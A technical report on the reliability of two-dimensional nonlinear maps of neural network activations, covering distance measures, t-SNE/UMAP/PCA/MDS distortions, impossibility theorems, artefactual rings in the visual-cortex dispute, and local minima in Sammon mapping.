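# Reliability of two-dimensional nonlinear maps of neural network activations

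## Activations as points, and what people read off a map

A two-dimensional map of neural network activations is a scatter plot in which each dot represents a network's internal response to one input. That response is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which a dimensionality-reduction algorithm converts into a position on the page. Researchers draw these maps to get a first impression of what a network has learned. Most use one of two nonlinear methods, t-SNE (from 2008) or UMAP (from 2018). Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list about fifty examples of their use to describe learned representations, but warn that a UMAP map by itself supports few confident statements about the data behind it. How much a map supports depends on which of its features the reader relies on.

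### From a layer to a cloud of points

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number for a given input. The numbers from one layer, in a fixed order, form the activation vector of that input. For example, a layer of 768 units in a language model produces 768 numbers for one sentence. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 768 numbers fix a point in a space with 768 axes, called the full space. A thousand sentences give a cloud of a thousand points, in which two sentences lie close together if the layer responds to them in nearly the same way.

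Many networks produce more than one vector per input at each layer. A language model has one for every token (a word or piece of a word), and an image network has one for every patch of the picture, so anyone making a map has to choose which vectors to use. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) fed a million photographs to an image classifier, InceptionV1, and kept the vector from one randomly chosen patch of each. The running example in this report uses the vector from the last token of each sentence.

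Nobody can read a table of 768,000 unlabelled numbers. Examining inputs one at a time shows only how the network handles those inputs, and the atlas project wanted an overview of everything the layer represents. Its UMAP layout placed animal heads near fur, and sandy ground near beaches and open water. Maps also reveal things that nobody was looking for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review by 21 specialists, mentions clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, along with wrong labels and duplicate samples. It defends maps as a source of hypotheses but advises against basing any definitive claim about the data on one.

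### A distance comes first

Whether two points are close together depends on how distance is measured. The usual default is Euclidean distance, the straight-line length between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across units. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It compares only their directions, so two vectors that point the same way are at distance zero whatever their lengths.

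The choice between Euclidean and cosine distance can change which points are neighbours. Suppose the first two values of vectors *a*, *b* and *c* are (3, 4), (30, 40) and (4, 3), and all their other values are zero. Vector *b* points in the same direction as *a* but is ten times as long. The Euclidean distance from *a* is 45 to *b* and about 1.4 to *c*, so *c* is much nearer. The cosine distance from *a* is 0 to *b* and 0.04 to *c*, so *b* is nearer. Both measures are valid, but cosine distance discards length, which loses information if length matters to the researcher. If length reflects something incidental, it can dominate Euclidean distance and hide other differences.

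A few very long vectors can crowd all the other points into a small part of a plot that keeps distances in proportion. Suppose 999 of a thousand vectors have length 10 and are scattered around the origin, and one has length 1,000. No two of the 999 are more than 20 apart, while the long one is about 1,000 from all of them. If the plot is 20 centimetres wide, the 999 dots fall within a patch at most 4 millimetres across.

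Language models do contain such vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence gives roughly 40,000 values at a layer, of which at most four are enormous. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition that a model has massive activations when its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. It also reviews earlier work that found these values in a few fixed units and on a few kinds of token: the first in the sequence, delimiters, and weak words such as "and" or "of". Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call the phenomenon pervasive and trace its onset to a single channel at the input of one feed-forward block. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the vector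 at an affected token then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. A Euclidean map that includes such tokens will therefore tend to show a compact, remote group that reflects token type and position far more than meaning.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts) maps activations from GPT-2 and LLaMa. The vectors at the first position were so long that they hid all other structure. The remedies were to leave out the first token, rescale every vector to length one, or use cosine distance in UMAP.

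Cosine distance can also mislead, because one oversized unit can determine the direction of every vector. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each of the 768 units in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet contributes to the average cosine similarity of random token pairs. In two late layers of XLNet, a single unit contributed more than 99% of the average. After they deleted one unit from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. Euclidean distance had a similar problem, so the remedy is to standardise each unit, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, rather than to switch measures. The units that dominated the similarities were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions, so an uncorrected map can show a part of the layer that the network barely uses.

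In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) uses the share of total variance that falls on the most variable unit as a quick check on whether to compare embeddings by cosine or by the rank order of their values. The share takes one line of code to compute and would be about 0.0013 if 768 units varied equally. Among nineteen text encoders, those with a share above 0.01 did better with rank-based measures than with cosine, by about 0.05 in rank correlation with benchmark labels. For those below 0.01, no measure beat cosine by a useful margin. This is a single-author preprint on sentence embeddings, so the cut-off may not carry over to the hidden layer of another model.

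### Three families of map

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and plots each point's position along the two. Each map coordinate is a weighted sum of the original coordinates, so the map is like a shadow of the cloud of points. Two points are always at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the map, but points that overlap on the map may still differ greatly along the directions it leaves out. Those directions can hold most of the variance. When de Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, the first two components held 6.6% of the variance.

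Multidimensional scaling (MDS) adjusts the positions of the dots directly, rather than choosing a viewing angle, until the distances on the page match those in the full space as closely as possible. A thousand inputs have 499,500 pairwise distances, and MDS takes all of them into account, large and small. Sammon mapping, a variant from 1969, gives short distances more weight. Classical MDS, a simple version, gives the same result as PCA when the distances are Euclidean.

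t-SNE and UMAP try to preserve neighbours rather than all distances. They find each point's nearest neighbours in the full space, then pull neighbours together on the page and push other points apart. The original distance between non-neighbours has little effect on the map. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters are more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, where PCA and MDS gave a fuzzy cloud, both methods produced many clusters with recognisable topics such as video games or mathematics. De Bodt and colleagues scored maps of four datasets by the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours that stayed neighbours, and by the correlation between map distances and original distances. t-SNE scored best on neighbours, while PCA and MDS scored best on distances.

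### What people read off a map

*Emblaze* (2022), which presents a tool for comparing embedding spaces, includes interviews with machine-learning practitioners. All of them had used methods such as t-SNE or UMAP to judge the overall structure of a space. They wanted to know why certain points formed a cluster and why certain clusters lay near each other, and some followed points along an axis between two words. Most uses of a map come down to five readings, each of them a claim about the full space:

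- Groups exist. The dots form clumps with gaps between them, so the vectors do too.
- Groups are far apart. A wide gap on the page means a large difference in the layer's response.
- A group is tight. A small clump means that the layer responds almost identically to its members.
- A point is an outlier. A lone dot marks an input that the layer handles unlike any other.
- Points lie along a curve. A string or ring of dots reflects a quantity that varies smoothly.

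A map can be right about some features of the data and wrong about others. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, show this with artificial data whose true shape they know. They made three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At low settings of perplexity, which sets roughly how many neighbours count for each point, t-SNE correctly separated the three groups but wrongly drew them at equal distances from one another. At perplexity 50 the distances were about right, but with 200 points in each group, none of the settings they tried reproduced them. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misreadings of such plots were common. A typical mistake, they say,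 is to believe that the gap between two clusters measures their similarity.

t-SNE can show clumps where the data have no groups, and the sharpness of the clumps is poor evidence of how distinct any real groups are. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE at perplexity 2 showed dramatic clumps. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any well-clustered t-SNE map can arise exactly from data with strongly separated groups and also from data whose groups are separated arbitrarily weakly. The theorem shows only that such data exist. Real activations may not resemble them, and the topics in the Wikipedia map were real.

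Different families of maps show outliers differently. The vector of length 1,000 from the earlier example would squeeze all the other points together in a Euclidean PCA or MDS map, but a t-SNE map might hide it. The same paper proves that t-SNE cannot place one point very far from all the others, and in its experiments remote points often ended up inside an ordinary cluster. *Activation Atlases* traces a curve across its map along which pictures of a single person turn into pictures of a crowd, but cautions that a path that looks smooth on the map may behave quite differently in the full space.

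### Three sources of error

Some errors occur because the map has only two dimensions. In two dimensions, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, while in 768 dimensions, 769 points can. No algorithm or amount of computing can remove this limit, though a third dimension or another pair of principal components may show what one plot left out.

Other errors come from the objective, the quantity that the method maximises or minimises. A property that does not enter the objective can come out wrong even in the best possible layout. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two clusters in a plane, one ten times as spread out as the other, and it drew them at about the same size. Because the data were already two-dimensional, the error did not come from reducing the number of dimensions. t-SNE adjusts its notion of distance to the local density of points, which expands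 dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. Correcting this requires a different method rather than more computing.

The remaining errors come from the optimisation. PCA has an exact solution that can be calculated directly, but t-SNE, UMAP, Sammon mapping and the usual form of MDS start from an initial layout and improve it in small steps. They can stop at a local minimum, a layout that no small movement of the dots improves even though a better one exists. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle, which correctly keeps the loop closed, and the other three each broke the loop in a different way. At perplexity 50, all five runs produced the same layout, apart from rotations and reflections.

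### Faithful and stable

A map is faithful for a given property if it shows that property correctly. It is stable if it changes little when someone repeats the run or slightly alters the data. Repeated runs can expose only optimisation errors, so a stable map may still be unfaithful, although people often take stability as a sign of faithfulness. An error caused by the two-dimensional page or the objective will usually recur in every run. The two clusters wrongly shown as equal in size are an example, since Wattenberg and colleagues report that repeated runs on such simple data give the same overall shape. Some maps in an unstable series may still be right, as two of the five low-perplexity maps of the knot were, but readers cannot tell which two from the pictures alone.

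Draganov and Dohn separated the two properties by changing the data. UMAP gave similar maps for a flat sheet of points, the same sheet with a line of points sticking out at right angles, and the same sheet with heavy-tailed noise in the third dimension, while PCA showed the differences. They then added 10 or 20 points exactly on the surface of a rolled-up sheet, leaving its shape unchanged. This changed the UMAP map considerably but not the PCA map.

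The GPT-2 and LLaMa maps from ICLR Blogposts compare the outputs of attention blocks with those of the feed-forward blocks that alternate with them. The two kinds of output occupied separate regions in every UMAP run, and PCA maps showed the same split. PCA has a different objective and no random start, so this agreement is better evidence than another UMAP run would have been. In some of the LLaMa runs, a few stray points landed far from the rest and squeezed the main cloud into a corner. In one such map, two strays from different texts lay almost on top of each other, although their vectors were nearly perpendicular in the space UMAP started from, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08.

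## What two dimensions cannot hold

### Four points at equal distances

In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. Four activation vectors that all lie at distance 1 from one another fit exactly in three dimensions, as the corners of a regular tetrahedron, but any two-dimensional map of them distorts at least one of the distances.

Sammon mapping spreads the error over several pairs. Its stress takes the squared error in each pair's distance, divides it by the distance in the full space, adds up the results and divides the total by the sum of all the full-space distances. Here every full-space distance is 1, so the stress is just the average squared error over the six pairs. If the four dots form a square with side *s*, four pairs are sides and two are diagonals of length √2·*s*, which gives

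stress = [4(1 − *s*)² + 2(1 − √2·*s*)²] / 6.

The stress is smallest, at about 0.0286, when *s* = (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. The diagonals are then about 1.207 long. A triangle with the fourth dot at its centre has a stress of at least about 0.067.

On the square map, two pairs appear 41% farther apart than the other four, although all six pairs are equally far apart in the data. There are three such squares, depending on which dots sit opposite each other, and all three have the same stress. The starting layout, not the data, therefore determines which pairs look distant.

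### Distances even out in high dimensions

In unstructured data with many dimensions, all pairs of points are nearly the same distance apart, much like the four equidistant points. If each point's *p* coordinates are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two points is a sum of *p* terms that average 1/6 each. The typical distance is therefore about √(*p*/6), which grows with *p*. The random deviations of the terms largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the distances stays near 0.24. That is about 48% of the average distance in two dimensions, 19% in ten, 6% in a hundred and 2% in 768. Mathematicians call this effect the concentration of distances.

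Points that are all equally far apart form a regular simplex, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* cites work from 1999 and 2001 for the claim that many real high-dimensional datasets are close to a regular simplex. It shows that tiny changes in the distances between points in such a dataset can completely change the t-SNE map.

A large set of equidistant points, called a simplex, cannot be drawn in a plane without distortion. If a thousand dots are all at least 1 apart, some pair must be at least 30 apart, because the discs of radius ½ around the dots cannot overlap and together cover a large area. A two-dimensional map of a thousand equidistant points must therefore either crowd some dots together or stretch some distances thirtyfold.

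Distances between activations concentrate less than distances between points with random coordinates, because the units of a layer do not vary independently. In *Artefactual Structure from Least Squares Multidimensional Scaling*, Hughes and Lowe expect most real datasets, such as image collections, to have strong correlations and therefore to lie near a surface of fewer dimensions. The fewer independent directions the data have, the less the distances concentrate.

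Nearly equal distances also do not prove that the data lack structure. Suppose that two round Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are 8 apart. Projecting the points onto the line through the centres would separate the clouds almost without error. But the average distance is 39.2 between two points of the same cloud and 40.0 between points of different clouds, a gap smaller than the distances' standard deviation of about 1. A method that tries to fit all the distances therefore gets little information about the groups. A two-dimensional map can still show the two groups, even though it cannot preserve the distances. Given a thousand points, PCA would find the groups easily because the variance along the line through the centres is 17 times the variance in any other direction.

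### Neighbours do not fit either

t-SNE and UMAP can be defended because they are designed to preserve only neighbours, not distances. The four points do not count against this defence, because each has the other three as neighbours, and this remains true when they are drawn as a square. But Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for any fixed number of dimensions, most patterns of neighbours cannot be preserved once there are enough points.

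Their proof discards the coordinates and keeps only a neighbour graph, which has a vertex for each data point and an edge between every two points that count as neighbours. A map preserves the graph if there is a cut-off distance *r* such that

- any two neighbours are less than *r* apart on the map, and
- any two non-neighbours are at least α·*r* apart.

The number α sets how strict the requirement is. At α = 1, a reader could recover the whole graph by joining all dots closer than *r*. At α = 0.5, non-neighbours may be as close as *r*/2, so some may be closer together than some neighbours. At α = 2 or more, no map of any kind meets the requirement unless the graph consists of separate groups in which every point neighbours every other. The theorem therefore covers values between 0 and 2. Non-neighbours may be any distance apart beyond α·*r*.

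For more than 82 points, the theorem holds for all but a tiny fraction, at most 2^(−*n*/5), of the possible graphs on *n* points. Each of the others needs at least

(log *n* − log 4) / (2 log(8/α))

dimensions, a number that grows without limit as points are added. A second part of the theorem covers graphs in which every point has the same even number of neighbours, four or more. Most of these need a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast, in proportion to log *n* / log log *n*.

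"Dimension" here means doubling dimension, the smallest whole number *d* such that 2^*d* balls of half the radius can cover any ball in the space. The definition also applies to curved surfaces and unusual measures of distance, so the theorem rules out most attempts to avoid the problem by using a curved surface instead of a flat page.

The proof works by counting how many dots fit into a small area, as an example in the plane shows. Suppose that 1,000 points have ten neighbours each, and that any point can be reached from any other in at most five steps between neighbours. Each step covers less than *r* on the map, so any two dots are less than 5*r* apart. If we pick a point, cross out its ten neighbours, and repeat with the points that remain, we end up with at least 91 points, no two of which are neighbours. At α = 1 their dots must all be at least *r* apart, so discs of radius *r*/2 around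 them do not overlap. But all these discs lie in a region less than 6*r* wide, which has room for at most 36 of them, so no flat map can preserve this graph.

The general formula is much weaker than this at the size of an ordinary scatter plot. For a thousand points and α = 1 it gives a lower bound of 1.3 dimensions, and since the plane has doubling dimension 3, the formula excludes the plane only above about a million points. Snoeck and colleagues have a far stronger bound for ordinary Euclidean space at α = 1: all but a fraction 2^(−*n*) of graphs need at least *n*/15 − 1/4 dimensions, which is about 66 for a thousand points. This bound assumes no overlap between neighbours and non-neighbours, and it describes graphs in which a typical point neighbours half of the others. The graphs behind t-SNE and UMAP maps are much sparser. If every point has *k* neighbours, on the order of *k*² log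 *n* Euclidean dimensions are enough, which is still far more than two.

Older impossibility results concern maps that keep every distance to within a fixed factor. Any such map also preserves neighbours, with an α that depends on the factor, but a map can preserve neighbours without preserving distances. For example, equidistant points can sit one unit apart along a straight line without changing the neighbour graph, because either all pairs are neighbours or none are, but most of the distances are then badly wrong. Preserving neighbours is therefore easier, so a proof that it is impossible rules out more maps. For typical graphs, preserving neighbours requires a number of dimensions that grows with log *n*, as does keeping all distances nearly exact.

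### Data that do fit

The theorem is about most graphs, and the neighbour graph of a real layer may be an exception. If a thousand points are spaced evenly along a curve in the full space, and each point's neighbours are the five on either side of it, getting from one end to the other takes about 200 steps instead of five. The map can then be long enough for all the dots, and even a straight line preserves the graph. Paths, closed loops and groups in which every point is a neighbour of every other all fit in a few dimensions. Data of low intrinsic dimension, which can be described by a few smoothly varying quantities, may therefore avoid the problem, though Snoeck and colleagues leave the case of data on curved surfaces open.

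Clusters help, but often only partly. Snoeck and colleagues analysed random graphs with *k* groups, in which two points are neighbours with probability *p* if they share a group and *q* if they don't. For these graphs, the bound is a weighted mix of log *n* and log *k*, with weight 1 − (*p* − *q* + *pq*) on log *n*. If all points within a group are neighbours, this weight is zero, and for α up to 1 only the number of groups matters. If *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.01, the weight is still about one half. Two dimensions may therefore be enough to represent the groups but not which points are neighbours within them. This is compatible with earlier proofs that t-SNE separates well-separated clusters, since those proofs concern whole groups.

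Under this definition, a map also fails if even one pair is misplaced, so the theorem does not distinguish a map that gets 95% of its neighbours right from one that gets 5% right. Snoeck and colleagues list as an open question what fraction of neighbourhoods can be preserved in a given number of dimensions. For a particular map of activations, that fraction has to be measured.

### What maps of random data look like

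In *Artefactual Structure From Topographic Mappings*, a master's thesis at Aston University, Hughes (1999) mapped data that had no structure to see what the provably unavoidable errors look like. He scattered 1,000 points uniformly in a cube of 5, 10, 30 or 100 dimensions, ran a multidimensional scaling program from 50 random starting layouts for each dataset, and kept the layout with the lowest stress.

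The shape of the result depended on how the stress measured error:

| What the stress compares | Shape of the map |
|---|---|
| Distances | A filled disc, rounder in higher dimensions |
| Squared distances | A ring, fuzzy at 10 dimensions and sharp at 100 |
| Third, fourth or fifth powers of distances (100 dimensions) | Three clumps at the corners of an equilateral triangle |
| Sixth powers (100 dimensions) | A cross with a dense centre |

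The three clumps are the most worrying shape because they look exactly like the groups researchers hope to find. Hughes suggested that this layout scores well because it has only two distances, zero and the side of the triangle. Few people use these higher powers, but squared distances are common. ALSCAL, the scaling program in the statistics package SPSS, is based on SSTRESS, the form of stress that compares squared distances.

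Equidistant points show why squaring the distances turns a disc into a ring. Suppose a very large number of points are all at distance 1 from one another. When the stress compares distances, an evenly filled disc of the best size has an average squared error of 0.180, and a thin ring has 0.189. The disc is slightly better, though its stress is about six times that of the four-point square. When the stress compares squared distances, the error is 0.400 for the disc and 0.333 for the ring, so the ring is clearly better. The 100-dimensional points are nearly equidistant, and their maps follow the same pattern. Sammon's weights would change little here, because they divide every error by nearly the same distance.

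Hughes and Lowe also derived the size of the ring. For structureless data in *p* dimensions, the variance of the map along each axis should be *p*/3 times the variance of the data along each axis. In their experiments this prediction was 16.4% too low at 5 dimensions and 1.4% too low at 100.

Most of the 50 runs under squared distances ended at low stress values, so Hughes concluded that local minima did not cause the false ring and that any single run would probably show it. The map is stable across runs but unfaithful in each, and only changing the stress function or comparing the map with one of null data would reveal the problem. The rings and curves that researchers find in maps of language-model activations need the same checks.

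Hughes and Lowe saw no spurious patterns in the discs, which is fair for clusters, but a disc can still mislead a reader looking for outliers. Its middle and edge suggest that some inputs are typical and others unusual. In the 100-dimensional cube, however, almost all the points are about equally far from the centre (mean distance 2.9, standard deviation 0.13), so a dot's distance from the middle of the disc is mostly a result of flattening.

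### The visual cortex dispute

A few years earlier, Young (1992) had published a map with a suspicious ring in *Nature*, in *Objective analysis of the topological organization of the primate cortical visual system*. Young applied scaling to the connections between areas of the macaque visual cortex. According to Hughes, the data were a table of 30 areas. A pair scored 2 if the areas sent connections to each other, 1 if the connection ran only one way, and 0 if no connection was known, whether or not anatomists had looked for one. Young used nonmetric scaling, which tries to match only the rank order of the dissimilarities, and the program minimised SSTRESS.

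The thirty areas formed a ring. Two arms ran around it from V1, where visual signals enter the cortex, and met on the far side near areas A46 and STPa. Young identified the arms with the dorsal and ventral streams, the two pathways into which a long-standing hypothesis divides visual processing. He took the map as strong evidence for that hypothesis and for the idea that the two streams rejoin.

Simmen, Goodhill and Willshaw (1994), in *Scaling and brain connectivity*, replied by filling tables with random zeros, ones and twos and mapping them with nonmetric scaling. These maps were also rings, and the squared correlation between the dissimilarities and the map distances was only slightly lower for the random tables than for Young's data. Simmen and colleagues concluded that the data were not purely random but that Young's map probably mixed real structure with an artefact of the method.

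The argument continued in 1995 with two papers in the same volume of a Royal Society journal. In *An evaluation of the use of multidimensional scaling for understanding brain connectivity*, the three critics tested nonmetric scaling on data with known geometry and found a strong bias towards rings when the dissimilarities take only a few values. In *Non-metric multidimensional scaling in the analysis of neuroanatomical connection data*, Young, Scannell and colleagues compared the cortex maps with independent analyses and also tested how well the method recovers known structure.

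The dissimilarities can take only three values, so they give a scaling method little information. By Young's count, each area sends and receives only about ten connections, so a large share of the 435 pairs tie at the maximum. To that extent, the thirty areas resemble equidistant points, even though the brain's wiring is far from random. Some of the ties also reflect gaps in anatomists' knowledge.

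Hughes reanalysed the table with metric scaling, which fits the map's distances to the dissimilarities themselves, using a thousand random starts for each version of the stress. With squared distances he got a ring very similar to Young's. With plain distances the ring was weaker, and connections between areas such as V4 and TF could run across the middle. He judged that the second map was probably more accurate and that it gave less support to the two streams. Because Young's method was nonmetric, the reanalysis cannot show how much of the original ring was false.

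A bias towards rings most weakens Young's claim that the streams come together again, because two arms that leave V1 in opposite directions around any ring must meet on the other side. The bias does not explain why areas of the same stream ended up next to each other, since random data would put them around the ring in random order. The claim that few connections run between the streams does not depend on the map. Anyone can check it by counting entries in the table, as long as they assign the areas to streams on grounds other than their positions in the ring.

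## How Sammon mapping works and where it gets stuck

The starting layout contributed little to Hughes's false rings, but with other data it can determine which map a researcher sees. Sammon mapping is a good method for studying this because its objective is one short formula and its optimiser is a simple rule for moving dots.

### The stress

Sammon (1969), in *A Nonlinear Mapping for Data Structure Analysis*, introduced the method, which looks for the layout with the lowest value of

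E = (1 / Σ *d\**) · Σ (*d\** − *d*)² / *d\**.

Here *d\** is the distance between two points in the full space, *d* is the distance between their dots on the map, and both sums run over all pairs. A perfect map has a stress of 0. If all the dots sat on the same spot, every *d* would be 0 and the stress would be 1.

Dividing by *d\** inside the sum makes an error on a short distance count more than an equal error on a long one. Suppose two points are 1 apart, two others are 10 apart, and the map gets both distances wrong by 0.5. The short pair adds 0.5²/1 = 0.25 to the sum, and the long pair adds 0.5²/10 = 0.025. Plain metric scaling sums the squared errors without dividing them, so each pair would add 0.25. Kukal and Tvrdík, in *Sammon's Mapping as Subject of Heuristic Minimization*, describe Sammon's formula as a compromise between plain metric scaling and a purely relative measure, which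 divides by the square of *d\** and would add only 0.0025 for the long pair.

Long distances still count for more when errors are proportional to distance. A 10% error adds 0.01 to the sum for a distance of 1 and 0.1 for a distance of 10. Tipping's doctoral thesis, *Topographic Mappings and Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (1996), points this out and adds that Sammon's paper gives no reason for the division. The University of Illinois' *Lecture 4* gives one, which is that remote outliers would otherwise dominate the stress. The division weakens their influence but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 999 vectors of length 10 and one of length 1,000, most of the ordinary vectors are about 14 apart if they point in unrelated directions. A 10% error adds 0.14 for one of those distances and 10 for a distance to the long vector. A Sammon map will therefore put the long vector far away and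 squeeze the rest together, much as plain scaling does.

Because the distance between every pair of points counts toward the mapping error, a Sammon map can show how far apart groups are and how widely each one spreads, which t-SNE often gets wrong. Tipping mapped three artificial clusters of three-dimensional points. Two were close together, and the third was far away and twice as wide. The map showed both the large gap and the greater width. PCA did nearly as well on these simple data.

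### Moving the dots

The algorithm first computes the distance between every pair of points in the full space. It then needs a starting layout, which may be random or come from PCA.

Next it works out which way to move each dot. For a dot at position **y**ᵢ, the gradient of the stress is

∂E/∂**y**ᵢ = −(2 / Σ *d\**) · Σⱼ [(*d\**ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢⱼ) / (*d\**ᵢⱼ *d*ᵢⱼ)] · (**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ).

Each pair of dots acts like a spring, which pushes them apart if they are too close and pulls them together if they are too far apart. The strength of the push or pull is (*d\** − *d*)/*d\**, the proportional error in that distance. The gradient adds up the forces from all the springs attached to a dot, and moving the dot against the gradient lowers the stress.

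The length of the step depends on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Each coordinate *y* of each dot moves to

*y* − α · (∂E/∂*y*) / |∂²E/∂*y*²|.

The step is shorter where the slope changes faster. The constant α, often called the "magic factor", shortens every step. Krömer, Prílepok and colleagues (2015) report in *Graph Visualisation by Concurrent Differential Evolution* that Sammon proposed values of 0.3 to 0.4, but that this range does not suit every problem. They also warn that the rule can fail near an inflection point, where the second derivative is almost zero and the step becomes enormous.

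The version in MASS, a widely used package for the statistics language R, starts with a factor of 0.2 and adjusts the step length so that the stress always falls. R Documentation's *Sammon's Non-Linear Mapping* gives a default limit of 100 iterations and a stopping tolerance of 0.0001 in units of stress, and says most runs converge in about 50 iterations. The function does not accept a distance of zero between different points, because the stress divides by *d\**. Anyone mapping activations therefore has to remove duplicates first, such as those from a sentence that occurs twice in the sample.

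Each iteration goes through all the pairs, so doubling the number of inputs roughly quadruples the work. The 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs from the first section would form about 118 billion pairs. Sammon put the practical limit at about 200 points on the computers of 1969. For larger datasets, he suggested clustering the data and mapping one representative point per cluster.

Tipping reviews two other shortcuts. The frame method of Chang and Lee (1973) maps a subset of the points in the usual way, fixes their dots, and places every other point using only its distances to the subset. With a subset of 500 out of 10,000 points, this uses about 5 million distances instead of 50 million, though later researchers questioned how well it works. Lee, Slagle and Blum (1977) placed each new dot at exactly the right distance from two earlier ones. For a thousand points, this preserves 1,997 distances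 exactly but does not control the other 497,503.

### A dot on the wrong side

A small example shows how the algorithm can stop at a bad layout. Take four points that already lie in a plane, so that a perfect map exists: A at (−1, 0), B at (1, 0), C at (0, 1) and D at (0, −0.3). Suppose that A, B and D are in their correct places and stay fixed there, and that only C moves. C should be √2, or about 1.414, from A and from B, and 1.3 from D. If C is at (0, *y*), its three error terms add up to

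2(√2 − √(1 + *y*²))² / √2 + (1.3 − |*y* + 0.3|)² / 1.3,

before the division by Σ *d\**.

| Position of C | Distance to A and to B | Distance to D | Sum of C's error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), its true place | 1.41 | 1.30 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.01 |
| (0, −0.3), on top of D | 1.04 | 0 | 1.49 |
| (0, −1.29) | 1.63 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

If C starts at (0, 0), it ends up in its true place. With α = 0.3, the first step overshoots to a height of 1.26 because the second derivative at (0, 0) is only 0.37, and later steps bring C back towards 1. If C starts at (0, −0.6), it moves down instead. The first three steps take it to heights of −0.91, −1.04 and −1.12, and it stops near −1.29. There it is too far from A and B and too close to D, so the upward pull from A and B cancels the downward push from D. A small movement in any direction increases the error, so this is a local minimum.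 To reach its true place, C would have to pass D. Even on the easiest route, between D and either A or B, the error rises from 0.14 to about 1.03 before it falls to zero.

D is trapped only because the other dots are fixed. If they could move too, C would push D up through the gap between A and B, and small downhill steps would lead to a mirror image of the true layout, with a stress of zero. In a map of a thousand inputs, all the dots can move, but each is attached to the others by 999 springs, which may still hold a dot like D in place.

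A third dimension would also free C. At (0, −1.29) the error rises in every direction on the page, but it falls if C moves slightly off the page, and from there C can move around D to its true place. *The tunneling method for global optimization in multidimensional scaling* reports a related pattern for stress in general. Scaling onto a line is especially prone to local minima, while scaling with Euclidean distances in the full number of dimensions has no local minimum worse than the best layout. Between these two cases, the severity of the problem depends on the data. Flattening the data therefore rules out a perfect map and also makes the best imperfect one harder to find.

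### How much the start matters

Tipping measured how often complete runs get stuck. He ran Sammon mapping from 1,000 random starting layouts on 45 flowers from a classic dataset of irises, each described by four measurements. The lowest stress was 0.0028, which 21.3% of the runs reached. The average was 0.0051, and many runs stopped at local minima well above the best value. Even a dataset this small and simple can have many bad layouts in which a run can stop.

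The best layout is harder to find for some data. Tipping cites a 1993 study by Mathar and Zilinskas that applied two-dimensional scaling to a table of dissimilarities between ten colas, where only an estimated 4.8% of starts led to the best layout. Ten independent random starts would all miss the best layout about 9% of the time for the irises and 61% of the time for the colas. A 95% chance of finding it for the colas would take 61 starts.

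Tipping started from PCA and reached the same stress of 0.0028 in a single run. Lerner, Guterman and Aladjem (2000), in *On the Initialisation of Sammon's Nonlinear Mapping*, compared random and principal-component starts on five real-world databases. Starting from a few principal components shortened training, lowered mapping error and made classification from the maps more accurate. However, they used a neural network to produce the maps, so the principal components set up the network rather than the positions of individual dots. Their results make a principal-component start a sensible default for the original algorithm, but do not show that it gives the best layout.

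Software packages differ in their default starting layouts. The R package MASS starts from the classical scaling solution, which for Euclidean distances is in effect a PCA start. Another R function, documented by Kisung You in *do.sammon*, uses a random start unless the user asks for PCA. A paper that reports only a Sammon map made in R therefore omits the starting layout, which can change the map.

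### Searching for the best layout

Krömer and colleagues used differential evolution, a method that can escape from a local minimum. It keeps a population of complete layouts instead of improving a single one. To make a new candidate, it takes the difference between two layouts, scales it, adds it to a third, and mixes the result with an existing layout. The candidate replaces that existing layout if it has lower stress. Because a candidate can be far from any current layout, it may get past a region of higher stress that small steps cannot cross.

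They tested four versions on eight small networks of nodes and links. They defined the distance between two nodes as the length of the shortest path between them. For five of the networks, the table compares their steepest-descent result with the best result from any version.

| Network | Nodes | Stress from steepest descent | Lowest stress found | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node linked to every other | 10 | 0.10990 | 0.10988 | 0.01% |
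| Petersen graph | 10 | 0.1191 | 0.1135 | 5% |
| Circle | 20 | 0.0195 | 0.0171 | 13% |
| Karate club friendships | 34 | 0.0554 | 0.0542 | 2% |
| Dolphin associations | 62 | 0.0478 | 0.0438 | 8% |

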